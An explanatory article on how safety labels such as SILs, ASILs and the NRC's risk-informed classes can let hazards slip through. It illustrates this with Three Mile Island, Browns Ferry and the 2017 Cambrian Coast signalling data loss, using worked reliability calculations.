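# How classifying AI by intended use can miss hazards from components labelled low-risk

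## How software is given a safety label

Engineers who build machines, vehicles and industrial plants check some parts more carefully than others, because detailed analysis, independent review and long testing are expensive and most parts can fail without hurting anyone. Early in a project, they classify each part by the harm its failure could do. This classification, or safety label, determines how strictly people must design, check and monitor the part. A low label exempts it from most or all of the stricter requirements. Engineers label software much as they label valves and relays, and regulators have begun to label AI systems too, most prominently under the EU's AI Act.

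Most of these labels come from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protection that depends on a device acting correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) uses an electric motor as an example in its basic guide to the subject. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation guards against the same danger but falls outside the field because it works passively.

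Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the example of a washing machine. The turning drum and the water are hazards, and the dangerous event is someone opening the door mid-cycle, which can cause anything from a wet floor to crushed fingers. A lock that holds the door shut until the drum stops lowers the risk without making the drum any less hazardous. The lock performs a safety function, meaning one intended to prevent or reduce harm.

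Safety labels also differ in what they are based on. For example, a remote-controlled plug might be sold for switching table lamps. Use-based classification goes by the intended purpose stated by the provider, so the plug would get a low label. Effect-based classification goes by the worst credible result of a failure. A buyer may well plug in an electric heater, and if the plug turns itself on while the heater is next to a curtain in an empty room, the house may burn down, so the plug gets a higher label. Capability-based classification goes by what the plug can do, regardless of its intended purpose. It can switch on almost any household appliance, from anywhere, for anyone who has the password. Functional safety standards are mainly effect-based, but their procedure starts with a statement of what the system is for, and every later step depends on that statement.

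### From a hazard to a label

The most widely used procedure comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Other committees have derived standards from it for cars, process plants and machinery. IEC published the current edition in 2010, and according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the next should appear in early 2027. Lundteigen lists 16 phases in the life cycle the standard prescribes, and the first five produce the label. IEC's guide illustrates these phases with a simple example, a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover that an operator lifts to clean the blade.

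Analysts first describe the equipment, its control system and its surroundings, and draw a boundary around what they will analyse. Lundteigen warns against drawing it too tightly. A ship's propeller, for example, is too small a unit on its own because it interacts with the engine. In *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* (2018), Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues tried a wider boundary on a group of vehicles that would haul material through an underground mine, some of them controlled remotely from the surface. Companies typically analyse and certify each vehicle in isolation. The researchers added the networks, the interfaces and the people who might misuse them, by accident or on purpose, and "quite easily" found hazards that the original scope had hidden. They were testing their own method and do not list the hazards they found, so the case shows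 that a narrow boundary can hide hazards, but not how often it does.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) makes a similar argument about AI, using the example of software that predicts where crime will happen. An analyst who draws the boundary around the statistical model alone will miss how police produce its data and act on its output. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe would draw the boundary wide enough to include the accident conditions that designers have some control over.

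Once the boundary is set, the analysts list the hazards, often in a workshop where people from several disciplines work through checklists. For the blade, they might conclude that nobody should be able to lift the cover more than 5 millimetres without the brake acting, and that the blade must stop within one second. Together, these two conditions are the safety function. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that the functional safety standard for cars covers only hazards that come from faults. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the function is not good enough for the situation or because a driver misuses it in a foreseeable way. For example, a camera system that works exactly as built but fails to recognise a lorry falls under ISO 21448.

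The analysts then rate how dependable the safety function must be. It must be more dependable if the blade could take off a hand rather than only bruise it, and if the operator lifts the cover many times a day rather than less than once a month. The analysts express this rating as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades, with 4 the strictest. In IEC's example, the cover interlock gets SIL 2. The grade applies to the function, so a single controller may run several functions with different grades.

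Finally, the engineers pass the requirement down to every part the safety function needs. For the blade, these are the switch on the cover, the electrical circuit, the contactors, the motor and the brake. In a larger system, software modules inherit their grade in the same way. A module that no safety function needs inherits no requirement, and can get a low label without anyone having studied it closely.

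### What the four levels require

Each SIL corresponds to a range of permitted failure. Lundteigen gives two versions of the scale. One measures the average chance that a function fails when needed, and applies to functions needed less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The other measures dangerous failures per hour, and applies to functions used more often or continuously. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) adds the matching risk reduction, which is one divided by the chance of failure.

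| SIL | Chance of failure when called on | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |

The accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the chance of failure on each demand. Lundteigen's example is a function that may fail at most once in 200 demands, a failure chance of 0.005, which falls in the SIL 2 band. If the plant needs it once a year, the dangerous event happens about once in 200 years. For continuous operation, SIL 1 allows at most about one dangerous failure in 11 years, and SIL 4 allows at most about one in 11,000 years.

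These figures suit a relay that wears out but suit software badly, because a programming error causes the same failure every time certain conditions arise, rather than at random. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard known as MIL-STD-882E, calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out historical data as a basis. For this reason, Lundteigen says that the SIL sets both a target number and how much effort engineers must put into architecture, programming methods, procedures and tools. For software, the effort matters more than the number, so a SIL 3 label mostly means that engineers must work harder on the program, and a low label allows them to do less.

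IEC states that the standard does not apply where a single system can provide all the safety functions and needs less integrity than SIL 1, the lowest level on the scale.

### A life-threatening hazard without a safety requirement

Carmakers use ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard derived from IEC 61508. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers using IEC 61508 derive the required safety level from accepted failure rates, while those using ISO 26262 sort each hazardous event into classes and look up the level in a table. The ISO 26262 levels are called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) and run from A, the least strict, to D. A function rated below A is labelled "QM", for quality management. It still goes through the company's ordinary quality control, but ISO 26262 adds no safety requirement.

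The table has three inputs. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether people can still avoid the harm. C1 means "simply controllable" and C3 means "difficult to control or uncontrollable". Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* specifies that this means control by the driver, not the car's own electronics. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) defines it more loosely as the ability of "the driver or system" to prevent the hazard. The looser definition is risky because a team could use it to lower the label on one piece of electronics by pointing to another.

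Suppose a software fault could pull a car sideways while it tows a heavy trailer down a steep road. People could die, so the team rates severity S3. Few drivers are in that situation often, so it rates exposure E2. The part of the grid for S3 hazards, as Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces it, looks like this:

| Exposure, at severity S3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
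|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The function gets ASIL B if the team thinks most drivers could not hold the car on the road (C3), and QM if it thinks drivers would correct the pull easily (C1). The code, the possible deaths and the frequency of the situation are the same in both cases, so the difference in label comes only from the team's opinion about drivers. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* reproduces the table with the same E2 row (QM, A, B). The original is in Clause 6 of Part 3 of the standard's 2018 edition.

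The level depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The trailer example scores 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 with C3, which gives B, and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 with C1, which gives QM. Of the grid's 36 combinations, 18 come out as QM, and three of those involve life-threatening injury. Each step counts equally, so moving from C3 to C1 lowers the total as much as moving from S3 to S1.

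This approach is reasonable because, if nearly every driver can handle a fault, money spent on preventing it would save more lives elsewhere. But the safety label depends heavily on the controllability class, and a later reader may see little of the reasoning behind that class. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that engineers attach measurements from fault-injection tests and observer studies, so that a reviewer can trace the class to evidence instead of being given "an opaque C-class assignment". SAE, the vehicle engineers' society, addresses inconsistent ratings by providing examples in its *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), but only for collisions that motion control systems such as steering and braking could cause.

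Low exposure can lower a label just as much. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) applied the table to emergency manoeuvres by self-driving cars. Some scenarios received a QM or ASIL A label because they almost never happen. But emergency manoeuvres are meant for rare events, and the researchers concluded that they could not set their safety goals from the ASIL alone.

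### Low labels next to high ones

A car or an industrial plant contains components with many different labels, and they often share a processor, a power supply or a data cable. Under the IEC's rule, if one system carries out several safety functions with different integrity levels, the requirements of the highest level apply to the entire system unless the functions are independent enough. Whoever wants a lower label must therefore prove that independence.

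Engineers must show that a fault in a component with a low label cannot disturb one with a higher label, which the standards call freedom from interference. For software, they need to rule out several kinds of interference. The low-labelled program might overwrite memory that the critical program uses, take up so much processor time that the critical program runs too late, or pass it a wrong value that it accepts. Running the programs on separate hardware is a fairly convincing safeguard against the first two. Wrong data can still pass between separate computers, so a diagram that shows them as separate boxes is not evidence that the third has been ruled out.

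Hänninen and colleagues cite a well-known failure of isolation, in which hackers remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee's brakes and steering through its infotainment interface. Considered alone, a car's radio and navigation screen would seem to need no safety label, because nobody depends on it to stop the car. The isolation rule is meant for faults rather than attacks, but the hackers could reach the brakes only because a path already existed from the infotainment system.

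Engineers may give a control system a low safety label because a separate protection system will step in if it fails. The low label is justified only if the two systems do not fail together. In a common-cause failure, a single fault, such as the loss of a shared power supply, disables both the control system and the protection system meant to catch its failure.

### How NASA and the Pentagon decide that software is not safety-critical

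ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 grade the functions first and then the software. Two American agencies assess software more directly, but their criteria differ in how they treat a program with no obvious connection to danger.

Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), software is safety-critical if it meets any one of five conditions:

- It causes or contributes to a hazardous condition or event.
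- It controls or mitigates such a condition or event.
- It controls safety-critical functions.
- It limits the damage if a hazardous event occurs.
- It detects and reports a potentially hazardous state and takes corrective action.

A program that never sends commands to hardware still meets the first condition if its output contributes to a hazard. But NASA also requires analysts to trace the classification to a hazard analysis, so they can miss a program if nobody listed the hazard it contributes to. NASA's software handbook leaves the evaluation to each project.

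Alongside this test, NASA sorts software into six classes based partly on its use, from Class A for spacecraft that carry people to Class F for business and office computing. Under NASA's guidance, all safety-critical software must be in Class D or higher, even if its intended use would otherwise put it in a lower class. Software judged not to be safety-critical must still meet the engineering requirements of its class.

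The Department of Defense combines the severity of a possible accident with the degree of control that the software has. An NDIA briefing on the standard, from the US defence industry's association, puts the identified hazard first and the software's control category second. For a catastrophic hazard, meaning among other things one that could kill, the standard sets these minimum tasks:

| Control category | What the software does | Minimum safety work for a catastrophic hazard |
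|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows an operator information that calls for immediate action | As for category 1 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth |
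| 4, influential | Informs an operator who need not act to avoid an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| 5, no safety impact | Has no control over safety-significant hardware and neither provides nor carries safety-significant data | None |

The required safety work decreases gradually from category 1 to category 4. But category 5 software gets the same index whether a hazard is catastrophic or negligible, and once safety engineers have judged it "Not Safety", nobody has to do any safety-specific analysis or verification.

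Category 5 is defined narrowly. Even software that only moves safety-significant data from one place to another does not qualify, so a careful engineer would put little in it. The weakness is that engineers choose the category before doing the analysis that could correct it. A mistake between categories 1 and 3 leaves much of that analysis in place, and it may expose the mistake, but if engineers wrongly place a program in category 5, they cancel the analysis that would have exposed the error. NASA's parallel classes offer some protection because the program still gets the checks required for its class, though those checks do not look specifically for hazards.

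### Five assumptions behind a low label

Whoever gives a component a low label under any of these schemes relies on five assumptions, whether or not anyone writes them down.

1. The purpose is fixed. The hazard list starts from a description of what the system is for, and it holds only if people use the system that way. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance feature switched on failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board, whose report Dobbe quotes, found that the design let the driver disengage for long periods and use the feature in ways that conflicted with Tesla's own guidance.

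2. The analysts have found the worst effect. Severity ratings cover only the events on the list. Leveson's definition of a hazard, which Dobbe adopts, asks for the system state together with the worst surrounding conditions, because a state that does no harm on a test track may kill on a motorway. Aviation authorities, who use severity classes of their own, depend on the same kind of foresight.

3. Something else will catch a failure. In the trailer example the driver is that something, and the C1 rating is a forecast of how well drivers will cope. In the military scheme it may be an independent safeguard or a second source of information. The forecast fails if the driver is looking away, or if a common-cause failure takes out the safeguard as well.

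4. The component is isolated. Here the rule is at least explicit, and IEC's default is the higher label. But engineers can only show isolation along the connections they know about, and a boundary in the wrong place leaves some of them out.

5. Nothing important has changed since. Lundteigen puts the operating life of a safety system at 10 to 30 years or more, during which owners replace parts, update software and connect equipment to networks. The Department of Defense advises engineers to reassess the control category of old software whenever it becomes part of a larger combination of systems. Hänninen and colleagues go further. They would have engineers reassess and reclassify any hazards they carry over from an earlier project, even where the function and its context have stayed the same.

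## Three Mile Island and equipment classed as not safety-related

US nuclear regulation classes every pump, valve, cable and instrument in a nuclear plant as either "safety-related" or not. An item is safety-related if, during and after the accidents assumed in the plant's design, the plant relies on it to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, shut the reactor down safely, or limit the release of radiation. Everything else is classed as not safety-related, including much of the machinery that turns steam into electricity.

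On 28 March 1979, a fault in some of that machinery started what was then the worst accident in commercial nuclear power. President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, to investigate.

### From a blocked filter to a melted core

In Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators, where the heat boiled a separate supply of water into steam that drove the turbine. The steam then condensed, and tanks of resin beads called condensate polishers cleaned the water before pumps returned it to the steam generators.

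Workers had spent much of the night trying to clear a resin blockage in one of the polishers. At about 4 a.m., water probably got into the air lines that operated the polishers' valves. The valves closed, and the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The polishers had caused similar problems before, and the plant's owner had not fixed them.

With no feedwater to carry heat away, the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened, as designed, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should have closed about ten seconds after it opened, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

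A light in the control room went out when the electrical signal holding the valve open stopped. The operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the signal was on, not the valve's position. The valve was still open at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the circuit's pressure, and a gauge showed the water level in that tank rising as the circuit emptied. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and about half of the core melted.

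### What the label exempted

The polishers, the main feedwater pumps, the relief valve and its indicator light were not classed as safety-related. According to the Kemeny Commission, this meant that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not have to review them before it licensed the plant, and its inspectors ordinarily did not inspect them. Such items did not have to meet NRC design criteria, have a backup or be testable. No precise criteria determined which items were safety-related. The plant's owner proposed the classification and the NRC approved it.

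The reasoning for the relief valve was circular. The same pipe had a block valve, which operators could close if the relief valve leaked or stuck. The relief valve was classed as not safety-related because the block valve could stop a leak, and the block valve was classed the same way because the relief valve normally kept the pipe shut. Neither valve had to pass the checks that would have justified relying on it. The block valve did stop the leak as soon as someone closed it, at 6:22 a.m., but for over two hours nobody had realised that it needed closing.

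The Kemeny Commission objected to drawing such a sharp line between safety-related equipment and everything else. Equipment classed as not safety-related was exempt from most of the strict requirements, even though it could affect the plant's safety. The commission proposed ranking components and systems by how much they mattered to the safety of the whole plant.

It also explained how regulators had come to overlook small faults. They had asked what the worst possible equipment failure was and studied the rupture of a huge cooling pipe in great detail. If a plant could survive that, they saw little need to analyse anything smaller. But a large rupture requires a response so fast that it has to be automatic, whereas a small leak develops slowly enough for people to intervene, rightly or wrongly. Small failures also happen much more often. Effect-based classification can therefore go wrong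 when analysts judge the effect of a failure by its size and ignore what operators may do next.

### Training, the control room and the label

The commission blamed the accident mainly on human failures, rather than on the strict line between safety-related and other equipment. It concluded that "the fundamental problems are people-related problems and not equipment problems", and that without those failures the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators' training was "greatly deficient" for serious accidents, and their written procedures were confusing. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

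They had not received an important warning either. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, and operators there had also mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, wrote a memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions. Operators had still received none when Three Mile Island failed thirteen months later.

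Much of the official response concerned people and control rooms. The NRC's *Task I.D*, a summary of measures taken after the accident, covers mandatory reviews of control-room design and a console to display the plant's main safety readings. But the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* lists a review of safety classifications alongside a standard control-room design. The agency also made plants install indicators that detect the actual position of their relief valves.

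Training probably mattered more than the label. The operators had other signs of a leak, such as a hot pipe beyond the relief valve, but they discounted the hot pipe because the valve had been leaking before the accident. At Davis-Besse, the operators found the leak and closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The core was unharmed, though that reactor was running at only 9% power. A well-trained crew at Three Mile Island might have done the same, whatever the light showed.

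A stricter label could have led a reviewer to ask what the light measured, and it would have made it harder for the owner to keep running the plant with a leaking valve. The label was therefore a contributing cause, although a stricter one would not have improved the operators' training. Both the training and the label neglected something important to safety. In the commission's view, the people who ran the plant were "an important safety system", but the NRC and the industry had put nearly all their effort into the hardware.

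### Four boxes instead of two

A ranking like the one the commission wanted entered US regulations 25 years later. The NRC's *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* trace it to a 1998 paper on options for basing reactor rules more closely on risk. The agency issued the voluntary rule, *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components*, in November 2004, and it is now section 50.69 in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

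The rule keeps the old label and adds a second one for how much an item contributes to plant safety. The two labels together give four categories, called Risk-Informed Safety Classes (RISC). The rule mainly concerns "special treatment", meaning requirements beyond normal industrial practice, such as formal quality assurance and proof that an item will survive an earthquake.

| | Safety-significant | Low safety significance |
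|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | RISC-1: special treatment continues | RISC-3: most special treatment ends, but the owner must have reasonable confidence that the item will work |
| **Not safety-related** | RISC-2: the owner must ensure that the item performs as well as the risk analysis assumes | RISC-4: no special treatment |

RISC-2 corrects the fault that the Kemeny Commission found by bringing safety-significant equipment under supervision even when it is classed as not safety-related. RISC-3 saves owners money by easing the requirements for safety-related equipment of low significance. These lighter requirements can include condition monitoring, according to the IEEE Power & Energy Society's page *Risk informed standard for nuclear power plants*.

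### Measuring how much an item matters

To sort the equipment, analysts start with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the combinations of failures that could damage the core. Adding up the frequencies of those combinations gives the plant's core damage frequency, R. For each item, the analysts then recalculate R twice. R₀ is the frequency if the item never failed, and R₁ is the frequency if it had already failed. From these they get two importance measures:

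- Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R₀) / R
- Risk achievement worth = R₁ / R

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the present risk that involves the item failing. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would be multiplied without the item. Plants use guidance from NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, under which an item is a candidate for the safety-significant class if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2. For a common-cause failure of several similar items, the risk achievement worth threshold is 20.

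Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 50,000 years. It loses its normal cooling once in 10 years, and its safety-related emergency cooling fails in 1 of every 1,000 such losses. The operators can then start a pump that is not safety-related, which fails once in 20 attempts. This sequence contributes 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the core damage frequency, and all other sequences contribute 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

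If the pump never failed, only the other sequences would remain, so the pump's Fussell-Vesely importance is 5 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.25. If the pump had already failed, the sequence would occur 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ times a year. The total would rise to 1.15 × 10⁻⁴, which gives a risk achievement worth of 5.75. Both values are well above their thresholds, so the pump belongs in RISC-2.

The same plant might have a safety-related valve that fails once in 100 demands and contributes to only 2 × 10⁻⁸ core damage events a year, which gives it a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.001. If the valve always failed, that contribution would be 100 times larger, but the plant's total risk would rise by only about 10%, for a risk achievement worth of 1.1. Because both measures are low, the valve is a candidate for RISC-3.

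| Item | Old label | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup pump | Not safety-related | 0.25 | 5.75 | RISC-2 |
| Valve | Safety-related | 0.001 | 1.1 | RISC-3 |

Analysts need both measures because a very reliable item can contribute almost nothing to the present risk, even though the risk would rise sharply if it failed. Such an item has a low Fussell-Vesely importance and a high risk achievement worth.

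Both measures might have missed the relief valve at Three Mile Island. Suppose the plant in the example has a relief valve that opens once a year and sticks once in 50 times. The core is damaged only if the operators also miss the leak (a 1 in 100 chance) and the emergency cooling fails (a 1 in 2,500 chance). If those two events are independent, the frequency of core damage from a stuck valve is 8 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The valve's Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.004 and its risk achievement worth is about 1.2, both below the thresholds.

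In 1979, however, missing the leak and cutting back the emergency cooling were not independent mistakes. The operators made both because they believed that the valve was closed and the reactor was too full. If analysts assume that operators who miss the leak will always cut back the cooling too, the frequency becomes 1/50 × 1/100, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which is ten times the figure for the entire plant in the earlier calculation. The valve's class therefore depends on whether the analysts treat the two mistakes as independent.

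### Use and criticism of the rule

Plant owners were slow to adopt the rule. The Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first to get approval, in December 2014. The NRC has since approved it for dozens of American reactors, and Finland checks its own classifications with similar methods. The owner chooses which systems to categorise but must assess the whole of each one, so an approved plant may not have re-sorted all its equipment.

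That choice could weaken the rule as a remedy for what happened at Three Mile Island. Owners save money by moving safety-related items into RISC-3, but take on new duties when they find RISC-2 items. So they have a financial reason to start with systems that contain a lot of safety-related equipment, and less reason to study ordinary machinery such as condensate polishers.

In 2000, before the NRC issued the rule, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued that plants' risk assessments were too unreliable for regulators to use in this way. It objected that the assessments assumed that plants were soundly designed and built, that equipment did not age and that workers made few serious mistakes. An item can get a low importance score because the model leaves out the way it fails, so a low score alone does not prove that the item is unimportant.

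The rule and its guidance include some protection against this. A panel of plant experts reviews the results and can overrule a low score. Analysts calculate each importance measure for one item at a time, so it could miss the combined effect of relaxing checks on hundreds of items. NEI's guidance therefore has them raise the failure rates of all the low-significance items at once, typically by a factor of three to five, and calculate how much the total risk rises. In an inspection procedure, the NRC (2021) tells its inspectors to verify that owners monitor RISC-1 and RISC-2 equipment, consider the data they collect on RISC-3 items, and adjust an item's category or treatment where necessary.

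Pipes and other passive parts need a separate method. The industry's research institute, EPRI, starts with a fixed list of components that always count as highly significant, then searches each plant for others. The list draws on decades of experience with pipe inspection. The method can give a high rating to parts of systems that are not safety-related.

### Browns Ferry and a crowded network

On 19 August 2006, operators at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shut the reactor down by hand after both of its recirculation pumps stopped. These pumps push water through the core of a boiling-water reactor, and losing both at high power can make the reactor unstable. The electronic controllers that set the pumps' speed had stopped responding. Neither the controllers nor the plant computer network that connected them to other equipment was classed as safety-related.

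The NRC described the event in Information Notice 2007-15. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, concluded that excessive network traffic had caused the pump controllers to fail, and its tests confirmed that the controllers were vulnerable to such traffic. A device on such a network has to process every broadcast message, even irrelevant ones, and too many can leave it no time for its own tasks.

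The controller for the condensate demineralizer at Browns Ferry had also failed. The demineralizer cleans condensed steam, as the polishers did at Three Mile Island. The owner could not establish whether the controller had flooded the network or had failed because of traffic from elsewhere.

Nobody was hurt, the reactor shut down normally, and the safety-related systems were unaffected, which on a narrow reading supports the low label. The isolation rule protects high-labelled components from low-labelled ones, and the Browns Ferry incident did not violate it. But the rule does not cover how low-labelled components affect one another. The network gave the pump controllers and the demineralizer a shared point of failure, which an analyst assessing each device separately would have had no reason to look for. The owner installed firewalls to limit the traffic reaching the controllers.

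In 2009 the NRC adopted a cybersecurity rule that covers support equipment if tampering with it could harm a safety function, even if the equipment is not safety-related. Coverage depends on the equipment's possible effects, but the rule addresses attacks, while the notice on Browns Ferry describes a malfunction.

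## The Cambrian Coast line and a lower-rated subsystem feeding a higher-rated one

The network fault at Browns Ferry never reached the plant's safety-related systems, but in October 2017 a fault in a SIL 2 subsystem on a rural Welsh railway affected a computer rated SIL 4, the strictest level. As a result, trains ran without the speed restrictions that protected people at level crossings, though nobody was hurt. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) published its findings in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

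The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli. Since 2011 they have had no signals beside the track. Instead, a computer at Machynlleth, the radio block centre, sends each train a radio message setting how far it may go and how fast. The driver sees the speed limit on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces it. The European specification for this kind of signalling requires SIL 4 for keeping trains within their limits, and makes no exception for temporary ones.

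Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all on the coast line to Pwllheli. Each slowed trains near a level crossing so that people had time to see them coming and cross safely.

### The restart and the fourth train

Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself. A train had requested a stretch of track that it had already released, and the software restarts as a precaution when it detects such a conflict. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. The signallers followed their usual procedure, and trains were moving again by about 11:19 p.m.

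The next morning, three trains ran along the coast without receiving the restrictions, and none of their drivers reported a problem. Drivers receive a weekly notice listing the restrictions, but RAIB thought they might trust the cab display over their memory of the notice. At about 10:02 a.m. a fourth train ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber. Its driver reported a fault, and a technician then found that no train was receiving any temporary restrictions.

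At many of the seven places, the loss made little difference because trains were already slowing for a station or a permanent speed limit. But the consequences could have been serious at the others if someone had been using the crossing, as RAIB noted in its interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018).

### One thread with two jobs

The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but it kept temporary ones in memory that a restart wipes. A subsystem called GEST, short for the French name of a terminal for managing temporary signals, had to load them again. After a restart, the procedure was meant to work like this:

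1. The GEST server sends its stored copy of the restrictions to the radio block centre.
2. The radio block centre reports back which restrictions it now holds.
3. The GEST server compares the two sets and updates the signallers' screen, with green flags for restrictions that match and red flags for errors.
4. The signallers compare the screen with a printed list.
5. If everything matches, they click a button that lets trains run. The server should activate this button only if its own comparison found no errors.

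One part of the server's program, called the Operation thread, handled both the reloading in step 1 and the comparison in step 3, and it stopped working. No alarm sounded, because nothing monitored that thread and the two threads that maintained the links to the radio block centre and the screen kept exchanging messages every half second.

The thread sent data to the screen only when something changed. After it stopped, the screen kept showing the flags from before the restart, all green, and the button became active when it should not have. The screen matched the signallers' printed list, so it appeared correct. An error message probably appeared briefly on a terminal in the equipment room, where nobody normally worked, and neither the signallers' training nor the manual explained it.

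RAIB concluded that a corrupted database had probably stopped the thread. GEST stored each restriction in two formats under the same identity, and laboratory tests showed that the thread stopped if it could not match the two. RAIB could not be certain, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service.

GEST also had a standby server, but it copied the main server's database every five seconds, so it would have copied a corrupted record too. When a technician restarted the standby server with data from the main one, it produced the same error message that engineers later saw in the laboratory with a corrupted database.

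### Why the designers accepted SIL 2

The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), chose SIL 2 for GEST knowing that the restrictions needed more protection than a SIL 2 subsystem could give. Its designers added the signallers' check to make up the difference. They also recorded in their hazard log that GEST might fail to load or display the correct restrictions, and they required the screen always to match the data in the radio block centre.

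Two fairly reliable protections can together be as reliable as one extremely reliable one, but only if they are independent. Ansaldo had assumed they were, and RAIB identified this assumption as the reason the system fell short of its intended safety level.

Rail engineers do combine lower-rated parts in this way, but under strict conditions. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity Within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a railway industry guide, accepts certain combinations if the two functions are physically separate and use different design principles. Without evidence of independence, the reloading of restrictions would have inherited SIL 4 from the function it supported.

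The guide is also stricter than Ansaldo was. The weakest pair it accepts for a SIL 4 function is two SIL 3 functions, and it warns that people cannot be relied on to perform as accurately as any SIL requires. By that standard, a SIL 2 server and a signaller would have been too weak a combination even with separate data paths. However, the guide appeared years after the design, and RAIB objected mainly to the lack of independence. RAIB also called the reliance on signallers undesirable, given how often the system restarted.

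### How a shared fault cancels the second check

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on independence. Suppose the radio block centre restarts 10 times a year, the reload fails in 1 of every 10,000 restarts, and signallers miss a wrong display 1 time in 100.

The reload alone then fails once in 1,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the signallers' check of the screen is independent, trains run without restrictions only when both fail. That happens 10 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour, which on paper is in the SIL 4 band, two levels higher than the reload alone.

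Now suppose that some of the failed reloads are common-cause failures, in which the same fault also leaves the old display in place. Engineers call the share of such failures β (beta). In those cases the signallers cannot notice anything wrong, however careful they are. The yearly frequency becomes:

restarts × chance of a failed reload × [β + (1 − β) × chance that signallers miss it]

| β | Trains run without restrictions about once in | Failures per hour | SIL band |
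|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| 5% | 17,000 years | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| 10% | 9,200 years | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |
| 100% | 1,000 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |

At 100%, the second check makes the system no better than GEST alone. Even at 10%, signallers who never missed a wrong display would lengthen the interval only from 9,200 years to 10,000.

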